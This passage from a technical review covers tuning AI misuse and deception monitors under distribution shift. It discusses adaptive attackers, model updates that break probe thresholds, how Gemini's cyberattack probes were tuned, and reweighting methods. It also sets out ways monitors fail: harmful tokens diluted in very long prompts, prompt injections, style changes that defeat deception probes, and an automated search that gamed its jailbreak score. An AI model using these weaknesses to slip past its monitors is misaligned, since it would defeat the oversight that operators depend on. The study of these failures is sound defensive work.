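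To select the Gemini probes, Kramár and colleagues used a criterion that gave the false positive rate on ordinary traffic a weight of 50, each false negative rate a weight of 5, and the false positive rate on harmless security questions a weight of 2. They chose these weights because attacks are rare and they wanted to flag almost no ordinary requests. Since the weights apply to rates, the trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms depends on how common attacks are. If 1 request in 100,000 were an attack, the weights of 50 and 5 would make one missed attack as bad as 10,000 false alarms on ordinary traffic.

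They had first given the false negative rates a weight of 1, but raised it to 5 because the resulting monitors missed too many attacks. This moved a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash from eighth to first among the candidates, although its error rates did not change. Under the weight of 1, a plain attention probe had come third despite missing 92% of attacks in long prompts. The operator can't determine the right weights from validation data, and so has to choose them before the search starts.

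How much harm a false alarm does also depends on what happens next. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) describes monitors as surveillance of users, whose false positives interrupt people or send their conversations to human reviewers. In its tests, monitors flagged a large share of users whose harmful requests the model was about to refuse anyway. If a benchmark labels those requests as harmful, the flags count as successes, but an operator might consider many of them unnecessary.

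### Users who respond to the monitor

A selection rule normally treats the target as the same whichever candidate is chosen, even if it is unknown. That is not true if some users want to get past the monitor, because what they send will depend on which monitor they face.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give a general mathematical account of predictions that change what they predict. Their framework covers people who adapt to a classifier in order to get a better decision from it. Applied to monitors, let $D(\lambda)$ be the distribution of requests that arrives once the monitor with configuration $\lambda$ is in use. The quantity to minimise is the performative risk,

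$$\mathrm{PR}(\lambda) = \mathbb E_{z \sim D(\lambda)}\big[\ell(z;\lambda)\big],$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on a single case. The configuration appears twice, since it determines both the monitor's verdicts and the requests it has to judge. An ordinary validation score varies only the verdicts.

An invented example shows the consequence for two candidates. The figures are the shares of harmful requests that each would miss.

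| | Neither in use | A in use | B in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A misses | 5% | 40% | 5% |
| B misses | 10% | 10% | 30% |

A performs better on data from before deployment, so the operator deploys it. Once users have adapted to A, it misses 40% on freshly labelled data and B misses only 10%, so the operator switches to B. The users adapt again, and A performs better on the next batch of labelled data. Each choice is correct for the data behind it, but the operator switches back and forth indefinitely. B has the lower performative risk, 30% against 40%, but the operator can learn this only by deploying both.

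*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) also makes the general point that historical data are a poor guide to outcomes under a model that nobody has deployed yet. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) explains that retraining doesn't necessarily help, because the new model changes the distribution again.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining settles on a final model if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (curved enough to have a single minimum) and a small change in the model's weights causes only a small change in the data. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle. Even when it does, the final model is only the best one for the data it produces, and another model might have a lower performative risk.

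These guarantees probably don't extend to choosing a monitor's layer or architecture, because those options are discrete and switching between them is not a small change. The theory also assumes that the same model always produces the same distribution, but attackers can keep learning about a monitor that never changes.

There is little evidence on how often adaptation changes which monitor is best. Only one of the eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues examined included attackers who adapt to the detector. Kramár and colleagues report that their techniques did not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, so a good score on a fixed set of attacks is weak evidence of how well a monitor will handle attackers who adapt.

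### How model updates affect ranking

A probe is trained on the activations of one checkpoint, a saved version of a model's weights. If the developer updates the model, the same prompt produces different activations, so the probe's inputs shift even if users send exactly what they sent before. Standard selection assumes that a candidate scores the same input the same way in validation and in deployment, and a model update can break that assumption.

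In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on two models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for four tasks: recognising harmful prompts, high-stakes prompts, personal information, and unsafe prompts among safe ones that resemble them. Duan then froze the probes and tested them after 12 kinds of model update, with six layers and five random seeds, for 2,520 completed combinations.

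Some updates used quantisation, which stores a model's weights at lower precision to save memory and computation. Others used LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training small additions to its weights. These additions can stay separate or be merged into the model. QLoRA applies LoRA to a quantised model.

| Update | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
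| Quantisation | −0.002 to −0.006 | 2% | 0% |
| LoRA, separate or merged | −0.04 | 43% | 14% |
| QLoRA | −0.06 | 54% | 14% |

The drop in AUROC depended as much on the task as on the update. AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of combinations for detecting personal information, but in only 8% for detecting unsafe prompts among similar safe ones. The failures were also concentrated in particular layers for particular tasks. An operator who chooses a layer by its score on the old checkpoint could therefore choose one where AUROC drops after an update.

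Most of the information the probes needed was still in the activations. Duan retrained the probe on the updated model in 42 combinations and recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. A repair that needs no labels also worked. It runs the same prompts through both versions of the model, fits a map from the new activations back to the old ones, and applies the frozen probe to the mapped activations. In a separate test of 216 combinations, this method repaired all 111 that needed it. Recovering half of the lost AUROC counted as a repair, which is a fairly low standard, but the repaired probes for harmfulness and personal information came close to their original AUROC.

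### How model updates affect the alarm threshold

AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, so it can't show whether the old threshold still works after an update. If an update adds a constant $c$ to every score, AUROC doesn't change, but the false positive rate at threshold $\tau$ becomes what it used to be at $\tau - c$.

Shire and Kim (2026) measured this effect in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*. They chose each probe's layer and regularisation by AUROC on the old model, set its threshold so that 1% of harmless prompts would trigger the probe, and froze everything. They then replaced the model with a publicly released successor. Their main results cover 18 tests on 16 such updates, with models of up to 9 billion parameters.

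The false positive rate at least doubled in ten of the 18 tests and fell by more than half in one. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12% when a probe for the base version of Mistral-7B was used on the instruction-tuned version. That probe's AUROC fell by only 0.0058, which was the largest AUROC change in any test. In the test where the false positive rate fell by more than half, detection dropped from 73.8% to 36.5% while AUROC went from 0.978 to 0.973. No probe would have counted as stale under Duan's criteria in any of the tests.

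Eight of the ten increases came from the first group of nine tests, which started from base models, and two came from the second group, which started almost entirely from instruction-tuned models. The groups also differed in how the probes read the prompts, so the kind of update may not explain the difference. When Shire and Kim read the last token in the second group instead of averaging over the user's message, none of the false positive rates doubled and two more fell by at least half. Although that run also selected new layers, the result suggests that a probe's settings can affect the direction in which it fails.

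They tested several repairs that need no new labels. The table shows the first group's false positive rate after each repair, as a multiple of the 1% target.

| Repair | Multiple of target |
|---|---|
| Reset the threshold on stored harmless prompts | 0.98–1.02 |
| Keep the threshold's rank among the scores of unlabelled traffic | 0.98–1.09 |
| Recompute each activation feature's mean and spread on balanced training prompts | 1.01–1.71 |
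| Do the same on traffic that is 1% harmful | 4.7–24.4 |

Keeping the threshold's rank works only if the share of harmful traffic stays the same. When that share rose from 1% to 5%, detection fell to between 21% and 32%. Resetting the threshold on stored prompts avoids this problem, but an attacker who can tamper with those prompts can defeat the reset. The reset also restores only the false positive rate. In the Mistral case, the probe detected 35.1% of harmful prompts after the reset, compared with 39.6% before the update.

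Realignment, which had worked well for Duan, preserved AUROC here too, but it often left the false positive rate wrong. The rate missed its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases with one way of fitting the map, and in 13 of 27 with another. The two studies are compatible, because Duan judged repairs by AUROC and Shire and Kim also looked at the threshold, but an operator has to check both AUROC and the threshold.

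An operator choosing a monitor's settings can handle model updates more easily than rare harms or adapting attackers. The prompts and their labels remain valid after an update, so the operator can run the prompts through the new model and repeat the whole search for settings.

An agent's tools can change as well as its model. Abbasi and colleagues tested detectors on agents that used tools missing from the training data. When known tools made up less than about half of the calls, the ranking of the detectors reversed, because unfamiliar tools activated inputs that training had never adjusted. Randomly hiding tool names during training largely removed the reversal. This is direct evidence from safety monitors that the best candidate on the source can be a poor choice for the target.

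### Limited access to user data

Many selection methods for shifted data assume that unlabelled examples from the target can be used without restriction. For a monitor, those examples are private conversations, and privacy rules or promises to customers may limit what an operator can store or read. Labelling ten million randomly chosen conversations would also require a person or another model to read them all, though nearly all would be harmless.

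Even a company that runs its own model may test on approximations of real traffic. Kramár and colleagues removed personal information from the user traffic they used, and built their long test prompts by combining short requests with public code repositories. Their attacks came from security experts and synthetic generation. Limits on storing prompts also affect how an operator can reset a threshold after a model update. The updated model has to process the stored prompts again, so the operator needs their text. An operator who kept only the old scores would have to collect new prompts.

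## How monitors are tuned today, and what that has cost

Google runs activation probes on Gemini to detect misuse. In a study that Google DeepMind published in January 2026, Kramár and colleagues describe in unusual detail how they tuned these probes. They trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks and used validation data to choose among them. They then tested the probes on several kinds of prompt absent from the validation data, so their results show both what the tuning improved and what it missed. Other recent probe studies tune fewer settings, mostly on labelled data that closely resemble the training data.

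### How Google DeepMind tuned its probes

Kramár and colleagues collected nine kinds of prompt. They trained on five, validated on two and tested on all nine.

| Kind of prompt | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short harmless prompts | yes | yes | yes |
| Short harmless security questions | yes | no | yes |
| Harmless security conversations over several turns | yes | no | yes |
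| Long harmless prompts | no | no | yes |
| Short attacks | yes | yes | yes |
| Attacks spread over several turns | yes | no | yes |
| Long attacks | no | no | yes |
| Attacks combined with known jailbreaks (tricks for bypassing safeguards) | no | no | yes |
| Attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote as stories | no | no | yes |

They left long prompts out of training because the activations for prompts of up to a million tokens don't fit into the memory of the chips that train the probes. They also made the validation prompts differ from the test prompts of the same kind, so that the alarm threshold would not be tuned to the test distribution. For example, all of the short harmless prompts in the test set concerned coding, but none of those in the validation set did. The paper's description of the method leaves some other kinds of prompts out of validation, but an appendix lists validation examples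 for them, including 429 long attacks.

The score for each candidate was a weighted average of its error rates $e_i$:

$$L = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, e_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

The weights are those described earlier: 50 for false positives on ordinary prompts, 5 for each false negative rate and 2 for false positives on harmless security questions, which can look very much like attacks. Since the validation set had no separate set of security questions, the weight of 2 affected only the test score. The validation loss was therefore

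$$L_{\text{val}} = \frac{50\,\mathrm{FPR} + 5\,\mathrm{FNR}}{55},$$

where both rates come from short prompts. One percentage point of false positives cost as much as ten points of missed attacks.

They used this loss to choose the random seed and the threshold. They fixed the other settings in advance, using the layer halfway through the model, a learning rate of 0.0001 and a weight decay (a form of regularisation) of 0.003. They compared architectures by the same weighted average, computed on the test data.

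### What the choice of seed gained

For each architecture, Kramár and colleagues chose one seed out of 100 and compared its test loss with that of the seed with the median validation loss. Seed selection cut test loss by 0.008 on average, but the median reduction across architectures was only 0.003, and for one architecture test loss rose by 0.003.

The best seed on the test data was often much better than the one chosen on validation data. With the plain attention probe, the median seed had a test loss of 0.038, the chosen seed 0.035 and the best seed 0.018. The lowest test loss of any architecture's chosen seed was 0.025, so that best seed would have beaten them all. Averaged over the ten architectures, the chosen seed's test loss was about 0.014 above the best available, and selection on validation data achieved roughly a third of the gain possible from choosing by test loss. The true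 gap is probably somewhat smaller, because part of the best seed's lead comes from luck when 100 seeds are compared on a finite test set. Kramár and colleagues suggest that a better mix of validation data might bring the chosen seed closer to the best one.

Architecture made a larger difference than seed selection. They report that the median seed's test loss was 0.025 for the best architecture and 0.064 for the linear probe with mean pooling, a gap 13 times the median gain from seed selection. Their full results give the lowest median as 0.027, which hardly changes the comparison. They therefore recommend spending more effort on architecture than on seeds.

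Some of that gap may come from poor tuning of the linear probe. On public datasets, with activations from the open model Gemma-2 9B, the researchers' linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.814, while logistic regression, also a linear method, reached 0.944 in earlier work. The researchers attribute the difference to a learning rate, batch size and regularisation tuned for much larger probes. The linear probes for Gemini probably had the same problem, although the study did not test this.

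An operator also needs a way to identify the best architecture before deployment. Kramár and colleagues could use labelled test data for this. For further experiments, they selected a probe that beat the older designs on those data, passing over a variant with slightly lower test error because its results were more uncertain. When a probe is selected using test data, its error on those data is a little optimistic, just as a winning validation score is.

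They had less success rewording prompts. They wrote eight alternatives to the detection prompt for their language-model monitors, and none produced both fewer false positives and fewer false negatives than the original.

### Why the search could not find the long-prompt failure

The plain attention probe missed 87.88% of attacks in long prompts. When Kramár and colleagues included long prompts in its training, it missed 1.34%, but training cost 22 times as much. The next table compares several probes on short and long prompts. Its first column of figures shows results on the short test prompts, calculated with the validation weights, which approximates what a validation set of short prompts can measure.

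| Probe | Weighted error on short prompts | Long harmless prompts flagged | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 1.2% | 0.0% | 87.88% |
| Attention within sliding windows | 1.4% | 1.23% | 3.03% |
| Attention, with long prompts in training | 1.4% | 1.17% | 1.34% |
| Maximum over tokens, 20 scoring vectors | 1.9% | 82.14% | 0.0% |
| Linear, mean pooling | 2.2% | 0.5% | 99.13% |

The plain attention probe did slightly better on short prompts than the sliding-window probe the researchers selected. An operator who validated only on short prompts would therefore have no reason to avoid the attention probe, and might have a reason to prefer it.

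No search on that validation set could have revealed the failure, because any two probes with the same outputs on short prompts had the same validation loss, however they performed on long ones. Trying more seeds, layers or architectures would have produced more candidates but no information about long prompts. This is the earlier case of a source that doesn't cover the target, here in a monitor built for real use.

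The way attention pooling works explains why the failure depended on length. The probe gives token $j$ an attention score $s_j$ and the weight

$$w_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{n} e^{s_k}},$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens. Suppose that a single harmful token has an attention score 7 higher than all the others, which are equal. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, it gets 52% of the total weight. In a prompt of a million tokens, it gets 0.1%, so the harmless tokens determine the result. Nothing in the short training prompts would have pushed the probe to make the difference in scores larger.

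Taking the maximum over tokens avoids this dilution, but each additional harmless token is another chance for a false alarm. A probe that took the maximum, with 20 scoring vectors, flagged 1.12% of short harmless prompts and 82.14% of long ones. As a compromise, the sliding-window probe computes an attention-weighted average within each window of ten tokens and takes the highest average. Trained without any long prompts, it missed only 3.03% of long attacks.

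The researchers could tell that this design worked because they tested it on labelled long prompts. Putting some of those prompts in the validation set would have exposed the attention probe's failure too. This would probably have taken much less compute than training on them, since a trained probe has to score each prompt only once.

The weighted test loss also partly hides the failure. The attention probe misses nearly nine in ten long attacks, yet its loss was 3.53%, only modestly higher than the sliding-window probe's 2.64%. Someone choosing between probes by this loss would notice the failure only by checking the separate error rates.

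In a cascade, the sliding-window probe sent the roughly 8% of prompts with the most uncertain scores to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This combination had a lower weighted error than either monitor alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost of running Flash on every prompt. However, the error bars are wide, and the researchers swept the cascade's thresholds on the test data, which they consider acceptable because they varied only one parameter.

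### Searching for new architectures with AlphaEvolve

Kramár and colleagues also automated part of the design with AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program, a test scores each version, and the best versions become examples for the next round. They started with a plain attention probe, and AlphaEvolve generated and evaluated about 2,500 architectures.

AlphaEvolve optimised a different score from the one used for seeds. It multiplied each error rate by a weight and took the largest product:

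- 200 for false positives on ordinary short prompts
- 40 for false positives on long prompts
- 6.7 for false positives on cybersecurity prompts
- 4 for false negatives on short attacks, and 4 for those on long attacks

A false positive rate of 0.5% on ordinary prompts therefore counted as much as missing 25% of attacks. Only the largest product mattered, so a program could not offset a very bad result on one kind of prompt with good results on the others.

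The candidates trained on short prompts only, but their score included long ones. A program that missed most long attacks would therefore have scored badly, whereas the seed search had no such check. (The paper's main text excludes harmless long prompts from the score, while its appendix gives them the weight of 40.)

One of the early programs was a probe that took the maximum over tokens, with a learned weight for each of its scoring vectors. The final program took both the maximum and the minimum over tokens, and used learned gates and extra regularisation. The researchers estimate that the search closed about half of the gap between the original attention probe's test error and perfect performance. The improvement was smaller in the main comparison, which used a different score and retrained probes. There, test error fell from 3.53% to 2.53%, a drop of a little over a quarter.

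The AlphaEvolve probe was no better than the researchers' own sliding-window probe, which beat it 51% of the time when they resampled the seeds. The AlphaEvolve result is also less independent, because the search had used some long-context data that the main comparison reserved for testing. Kramár and colleagues doubt that this mattered much, since the architecture also did well on the public datasets with Gemma. But those datasets can't show whether the architecture's advantage on long prompts is genuine, because they had no shift between training and test, and the plain attention probe did equally well on them, with a median AUROC of about 0.98.

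The researchers warn that this kind of search exploits weaknesses in its score. They believe much of the early improvement came from lucky seeds, and later scored each program on several seeds to reduce the noise. In a separate run meant to improve jailbreak prompts, AlphaEvolve sometimes produced prompts so long that they crashed the servers, because the score counted a missing response as a success. The researchers recommend starting with small runs, tracking measures that the search does not optimise, and fixing the score before running a larger search. This takes considerable work, so people still had to check what the automated search was optimising.

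### How other studies choose the layer and the regularisation

Three more studies show how researchers usually choose these settings. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) trained probes for deception, high-stakes situations and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim). In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) tested deception probes on four sizes of Google's Gemma 3 model. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) studied probes meant to distinguish tests from real use. The table compares their choices with those of the studies discussed earlier.

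| Study | Setting | How the researchers chose it | Data used for the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| McKenzie and colleagues | Layer | Five-fold cross-validation | Training data |
| Bajwa and Poesio | Layer | Five-fold cross-validation, by AUROC | Training data |
| Bajwa and Poesio | Regularisation | Copied from an earlier study | None |
| Kumar | Regularisation | Three-fold cross-validation over four values | Same domain as training |
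| Devbunova | Regularisation | Software default | None |
| Shire and Kim | Layer and regularisation | AUROC | Labelled prompts on the old model |
| Kramár and colleagues | Seed and threshold | Weighted loss | Separate validation set |
| Kramár and colleagues | Architecture | Weighted loss | Test set |
| Martin and Roger | Learning rate | Performance after in-domain training | Test set |

Cross-validation on training data leaves the test set untouched, but it measures only how well a setting works on more data of the same kind. Often it can't even separate the candidates. When Bajwa and Poesio chose a layer for detecting deception in Llama-3.1-8B, ten neighbouring layers had a cross-validated AUROC of at least 0.996, and two had exactly 1.000. They chose the earlier of the two. Scores this close to the maximum are almost no help in predicting which layer would work best when the data shifts.

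Kumar measured how uncertain such a choice can be by resampling the data. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the 95% interval for the best layer ran from layer 1 to layer 32 of 34. For the largest model, with 27 billion parameters, it ran from layer 9 to layer 61 of 62.

A monitor can also score highly by detecting the wrong thing. Kumar created deceptive examples by instructing the model to lie, but in 29–41% of those in the main dataset, the model may have answered truthfully anyway. The probes detected those examples as well as the real lies, with an AUROC of at least 0.998 for both. They may therefore have learned to recognise the instruction to lie rather than the lie itself, and a validation set built the same way could not reveal the difference.

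Bajwa and Poesio compared five probes for each behaviour, combining different linear methods and pooling rules. The ranking of the probes changed on shifted data for deception but mostly held for sycophancy. For deception, the probe with the lowest AUROC on the source data (0.948) came second on the shifted data, while one that had scored 0.996 came last, with 0.571. Most of the shifted deception data were role-play scenarios unlike the training examples. For sycophancy, the shifted data kept the same format and changed only the topic, and the same three probes ranked highest on both the source and shifted data. This fits the evidence from image and engineering models that mild shifts tend to preserve rankings better, although five probes per behaviour are very few.

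Copying a setting from another study also has risks. Bajwa and Poesio took their regularisation strength from a study of deception probes on a model with 70 billion parameters and applied it to one with 8 billion. Their best probe had an AUROC of 0.706 on the role-play data, compared with 0.964 in the earlier study. They consider the smaller model a plausible explanation, but they didn't try other strengths, so they can't rule out that the copied setting contributed.

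Monitors that train only on safe data still have to be tuned. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) group the activations from safe examples into clusters and flag inputs that don't fit. The designer still has to choose the layer, the number of clusters and the rule for measuring how unusual an input is. One of their two designs had the higher AUROC on Llama-3-8B (0.937 against 0.912), and the other had the higher AUROC on Gemma 4 26B (0.904 against 0.856). To repeat that comparison on a new model, an operator needs labelled unsafe examples, though neither design trains on them.

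### Choosing the learning rate on the test set

Martin and Roger fine-tuned their monitors on records of AI agents working in two simulated environments and tested them on records from two others. They chose the learning rate that gave the best results on labelled data from the test environments. This makes the reported performance somewhat optimistic, and an operator facing an unknown shift would not have those labels.

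Monitors trained on other data were trained with the same learning rate, although the best rate differed between datasets. One monitor, trained only on conversations about cyber harm, achieved 75% of the improvement that came from training on agent records. It might have done better with a learning rate tuned for its own data, so the comparison could understate how well training on one domain transfers to another.

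The learning rate also affected how well the monitors resisted prompt injections, which are text planted to mislead them. Training on examples with injections made monitors more robust across a range of learning rates. A monitor trained without such examples was nearly as robust at a well-chosen rate, but an operator who tuned the rate on clean source data would not know whether the chosen rate made the monitor robust to injections.

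### When no choice of layer helps

Choosing the best layer does not help if the probe fails at every layer. Devbunova showed this with probes for evaluation awareness, trained on activations from Llama-3.1-8B. The examples of tests were standard benchmark questions, and the examples of real use were messages people had sent to a chatbot. Devbunova matched the two sets by length so that the probes could not rely on prompt length.

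The probes instead learned to recognize the text's format. When a language model rewrote the chat messages as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems, the probes classified 94.3% to 94.6% of them as tests at each of the five layers for which Devbunova gives results. The same probes were at least 98.8% accurate on the original benchmark questions and chat messages. Using the correct labels to choose the best of those five layers would have improved accuracy on the rewritten messages by at most 0.3 percentage points.

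Kumar found something similar when testing deception probes across domains. For the 27-billion-parameter model, a probe trained on lies about facts had an AUROC of 1.00 on more examples of that kind, but only 0.147 on a dataset where the model contradicted its own beliefs. On that dataset, the probe usually scored honest answers higher than deceptive ones. Moving probes to the layer that worked best for probes trained on the target domain lowered average AUROC by 0.028 for this model and by 0.048 for the 12-billion-parameter one, though another layer might have suited the transferred probes better.

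Changing the training data helped much more than changing the layer. Devbunova added tests written as conversation and chat messages written in benchmark format to the training data, so that format no longer predicted the label. Probes trained on this data misclassified only 4.8% to 7.2% of the rewritten messages. Those messages came from the same four datasets as the training examples, so the result doesn't show how the probes would handle yet another format.

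Kumar's version of this experiment is a stronger test because it evaluated the probes on styles left out of training. Changes in writing style, such as pirate talk or slang, had reduced the largest model's deception probes to chance performance. After training on four styles, the probes had a mean AUROC of 0.983 on four others.

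## Reweighting labelled data to resemble deployment

If long prompts are ten times as common in deployment as in the validation set, an operator can count each long validation prompt ten times, a method called importance weighting. This makes the validation score correct on average if each input's correct label is the same in deployment as in validation, and if every kind of input that occurs in deployment also occurs in the validation data.

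### Why a weighted source score estimates target error

The importance weight of an input is its probability under the target divided by its probability under the source, $w(x) = p_T(x)/p_S(x)$. Let the loss $\ell(h(x), y)$ be 1 if candidate $h$ is wrong and 0 if it is right. Then

$$
\begin{aligned}
e_T(h) &= \sum_{x,y} p_T(x)\,p_T(y \mid x)\,\ell(h(x),y) \\
&= \sum_{x,y} p_S(x)\,\frac{p_T(x)}{p_S(x)}\,p_S(y \mid x)\,\ell(h(x),y) \\
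&= \mathbb E_S\big[w(x)\,\ell(h(x),y)\big].
\end{aligned}
$$

The second line replaces $p_T(y \mid x)$ with $p_S(y \mid x)$, under the covariate-shift assumption, and divides by $p_S(x)$, which must be above zero wherever $p_T(x)$ is. The last line uses labels only from the source, so the average of $w(x_i)\,\ell(h(x_i),y_i)$ over the validation set estimates the target error.

Hidetoshi Shimodaira used such weights to train models in 2000, according to *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024). In *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation* (2007), Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller used them to choose hyperparameters, running cross-validation with the error on each held-out example multiplied by that example's weight. They proved that when the weights are known and one example is held out at a time, the result is an unbiased estimate of the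 target error of a model trained on $n-1$ examples. The proof holds for any loss, so it covers a monitor whose operator counts a missed attack as worse than a false alarm.

On an artificial regression problem, weighted cross-validation chose settings with an average test error of 0.077, against 0.356 for ordinary cross-validation and 0.069 for the best possible choice. The gains were much smaller when Sugiyama and colleagues used real data, 14 sets of brain recordings in which the signals drifted between sessions. The weighted method beat the ordinary one on three sets and tied on the other eleven. The three gains were 0.6 to 1.3 percentage points on test sets of 112 samples, or about one sample each.

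### The two probes with weights

Probe A errs on 2% of short prompts and 40% of long ones, and probe B on 4% and 8%. Long prompts make up 5% of the validation set and 50% of deployment. A short prompt therefore gets a weight of $0.5/0.95 \approx 0.526$ and a long one a weight of $0.5/0.05 = 10$. The weighted errors are

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{A:}\quad & 0.95 \times 0.526 \times 2\% + 0.05 \times 10 \times 40\% = 21\%, \\
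\text{B:}\quad & 0.95 \times 0.526 \times 4\% + 0.05 \times 10 \times 8\% = 6\%.
\end{aligned}
$$

These are the true deployment errors, and the operator now picks probe B without having labelled any deployment prompts.

The weighted estimate is noisier, however, because 50 long prompts out of 1,000 carry half of the total weight. The effective sample size measures this loss:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

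The 1,000 validation prompts carry roughly as much information here as 190 labelled deployment prompts. Probe A's estimate loses even more precision, because most of its errors fall on the heavily weighted prompts. Its standard error is 4.4 percentage points, compared with 1.3 points with 1,000 labelled deployment prompts. The 15-point gap between the probes is large enough to distinguish from this noise, but a gap of two or three points would not be.

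With small samples, the weighted estimate can also have a skewed distribution, as Kouw and Loog (2018) showed in *Effects of sampling skewness of the importance-weighted risk estimator on model selection*. Suppose only 0.5% of source prompts are long, so that each has a weight of 100, and the validation set has 100 prompts. About 61% of such validation sets contain no long prompts, and most of these favour probe A. The remaining sets overestimate the errors by enough to make the average correct. An unbiased score can therefore select the wrong candidate most of the time.

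### When the source has no long prompts

If the source contains no long prompts, their weight is 0.5 divided by zero, which is undefined, and the validation set has no long prompts to weight. Short prompts get a weight of 0.5. The weighted errors are then 1% for probe A and 2% for probe B, but these include only the short prompts' contribution to the deployment error, so the operator again chooses probe A.

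If the source covers the target, correct weights average 1 over the source, so a lower average can reveal missing coverage. Here the weights average 0.5, the share of deployment prompts that the source covers. Rescaling them to average 1 removes this warning, because every weight becomes 1 and the score is the ordinary validation score again.

The effective sample size is a poor check on whether the source data cover the target, since its formula contains only source examples. It measures how even the weights are, so it can be high even when the weights are inadequate. In the heating data of Lawal and colleagues, it fell only from 64 to 47 when every target building had more glazing than any source building, but it was 12 under a milder shift in which source and target overlapped fully.

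### Estimating the weights with a classifier

An operator has to estimate the weights from data. Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller fitted one normal distribution to the source inputs and another to the target inputs, then divided the target density by the source density. Estimating the two densities separately works poorly in high dimensions, and while their brain recordings had only two to six features, activation vectors have thousands. *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection and Its Application to Covariate Shift* (Sugiyama, Nakajima and colleagues, 2007) proposed estimating the ratio directly instead.

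A common way to do this is to train a classifier that tells source from target. It needs no harm labels, because the operator knows which dataset each prompt came from. If $c(x)$ is the classifier's probability that $x$ comes from the target, and it trained on $n_S$ source and $n_T$ target inputs, Bayes' rule gives

$$w(x) = \frac{n_S}{n_T}\cdot\frac{c(x)}{1-c(x)}.$$

When the classifier's probability is near 1, a modest error in it causes a large error in the weight. With 1,000 prompts each from the source and the target in the two-probe example, there are 50 long source prompts and 500 long target prompts. A perfect classifier gives a long prompt a probability of $500/550 \approx 0.909$ of coming from the target, which corresponds to a weight of 10. A classifier that gave 0.95 instead would produce a weight of 19.

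The weights need to be more accurate when the candidates have similar target errors. Here a crude classifier would be enough, because probe B is chosen whenever long prompts get at least 1.2 times the weight of short ones, and the true ratio is 19. But if the classifier could not detect prompt length at all, every weight would be 1 and probe A would be chosen.

A classifier can also separate the datasets too well. It uses any difference between them, including ones that have no effect on a monitor's errors. If the validation conversations are synthetic and the deployment ones are real, the classifier may separate them almost perfectly by style. Nearly all validation examples then get weights close to zero, and the choice of settings depends on the few that look real. This is an inference about monitors, but it follows directly from the formula.

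### Deep Embedded Validation

You, Wang and colleagues tried to make the weights less extreme by computing them from a model's learned features instead of its raw inputs. Their method, Deep Embedded Validation (DEV), appeared in *Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2019) and scores each candidate in five steps:

1. Split the labelled source data into a training set and a validation set.
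2. Use the candidate to compute features for both sets and for the unlabelled target data.
3. Train a small classifier to tell the training features from the target features.
4. Convert its output for each validation example into a weight, and multiply the example's loss by that weight.
5. Average the weighted losses and apply a correction that reduces the variance.

The method selects the candidate with the lowest score. It uses features because domain-adaptation methods often train a model to produce similar features for source and target. More similar distributions have more even weights, and when losses lie between 0 and 1, the variance of a single weighted loss is at most $\mathbb E_S[w^2] - e_T(h)^2$.

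The correction in the last step is a control variate, a quantity with a known average that varies together with the estimate. DEV uses the weights themselves, which should average 1:

$$\hat e_{\text{DEV}} = \frac1n\sum_i w_i\ell_i + \eta\Big(\frac1n\sum_i w_i - 1\Big), \qquad \eta = -\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w\ell,\, w)}{\mathrm{Var}(w)}.$$

Suppose the 1,000 validation prompts include, by chance, 60 long ones instead of 50. The weights then average 1.095, and probe A's weighted error is 25% if it errs at its usual rates. Its $\eta$ is about $-0.42$, so the correction subtracts 4 points and gives the true 21%. Over many samples, the correction reduces the standard error from 4.4 to 3.5 points. *Robust importance-weighted cross-validation under sample selection bias* (2017) had already added a control variate to weighted cross-validation, and reported that this selected better hyperparameters.

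You et al. tested DEV on image classifiers. The table gives the selected models' average accuracy on the target data, in percent. In the partial Office-31 test, the target data contained only some of the source's classes.

| Selection criterion | VisDA (rendered images to photos) | Office-31 (office objects) | Digits | Partial Office-31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source validation | 66.4 | 82.6 | 85.2 | 87.2 |
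| Importance weighting on pre-trained features | 54.7 | 83.7 | – | 89.4 |
| DEV | 72.4 | 87.8 | 94.2 | 93.2 |
| Oracle selection | 72.6 | 88.2 | 94.5 | 93.3 |

DEV came within half a point of oracle selection in every test. On VisDA, it reached 70.2% without the control variate, so most of its advantage over the older weighting came from the adapted features. The older weighting did nearly 12 points worse on VisDA than unweighted source validation.

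The claim that DEV is unbiased needs a stronger assumption than covariate shift. Inputs with the same *features* must have the same distribution of labels in source and target, and this can fail even if each input keeps its label. Suppose the shift is in prompt length, and a candidate's features contain no trace of it. The candidate's weights are then all 1, and DEV gives it the ordinary validation score however badly it does on long prompts. For activation probes, this would favour layers that don't encode the shift over those that do. Using one set of weights would at least treat all candidates alike.

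### What later benchmarks found

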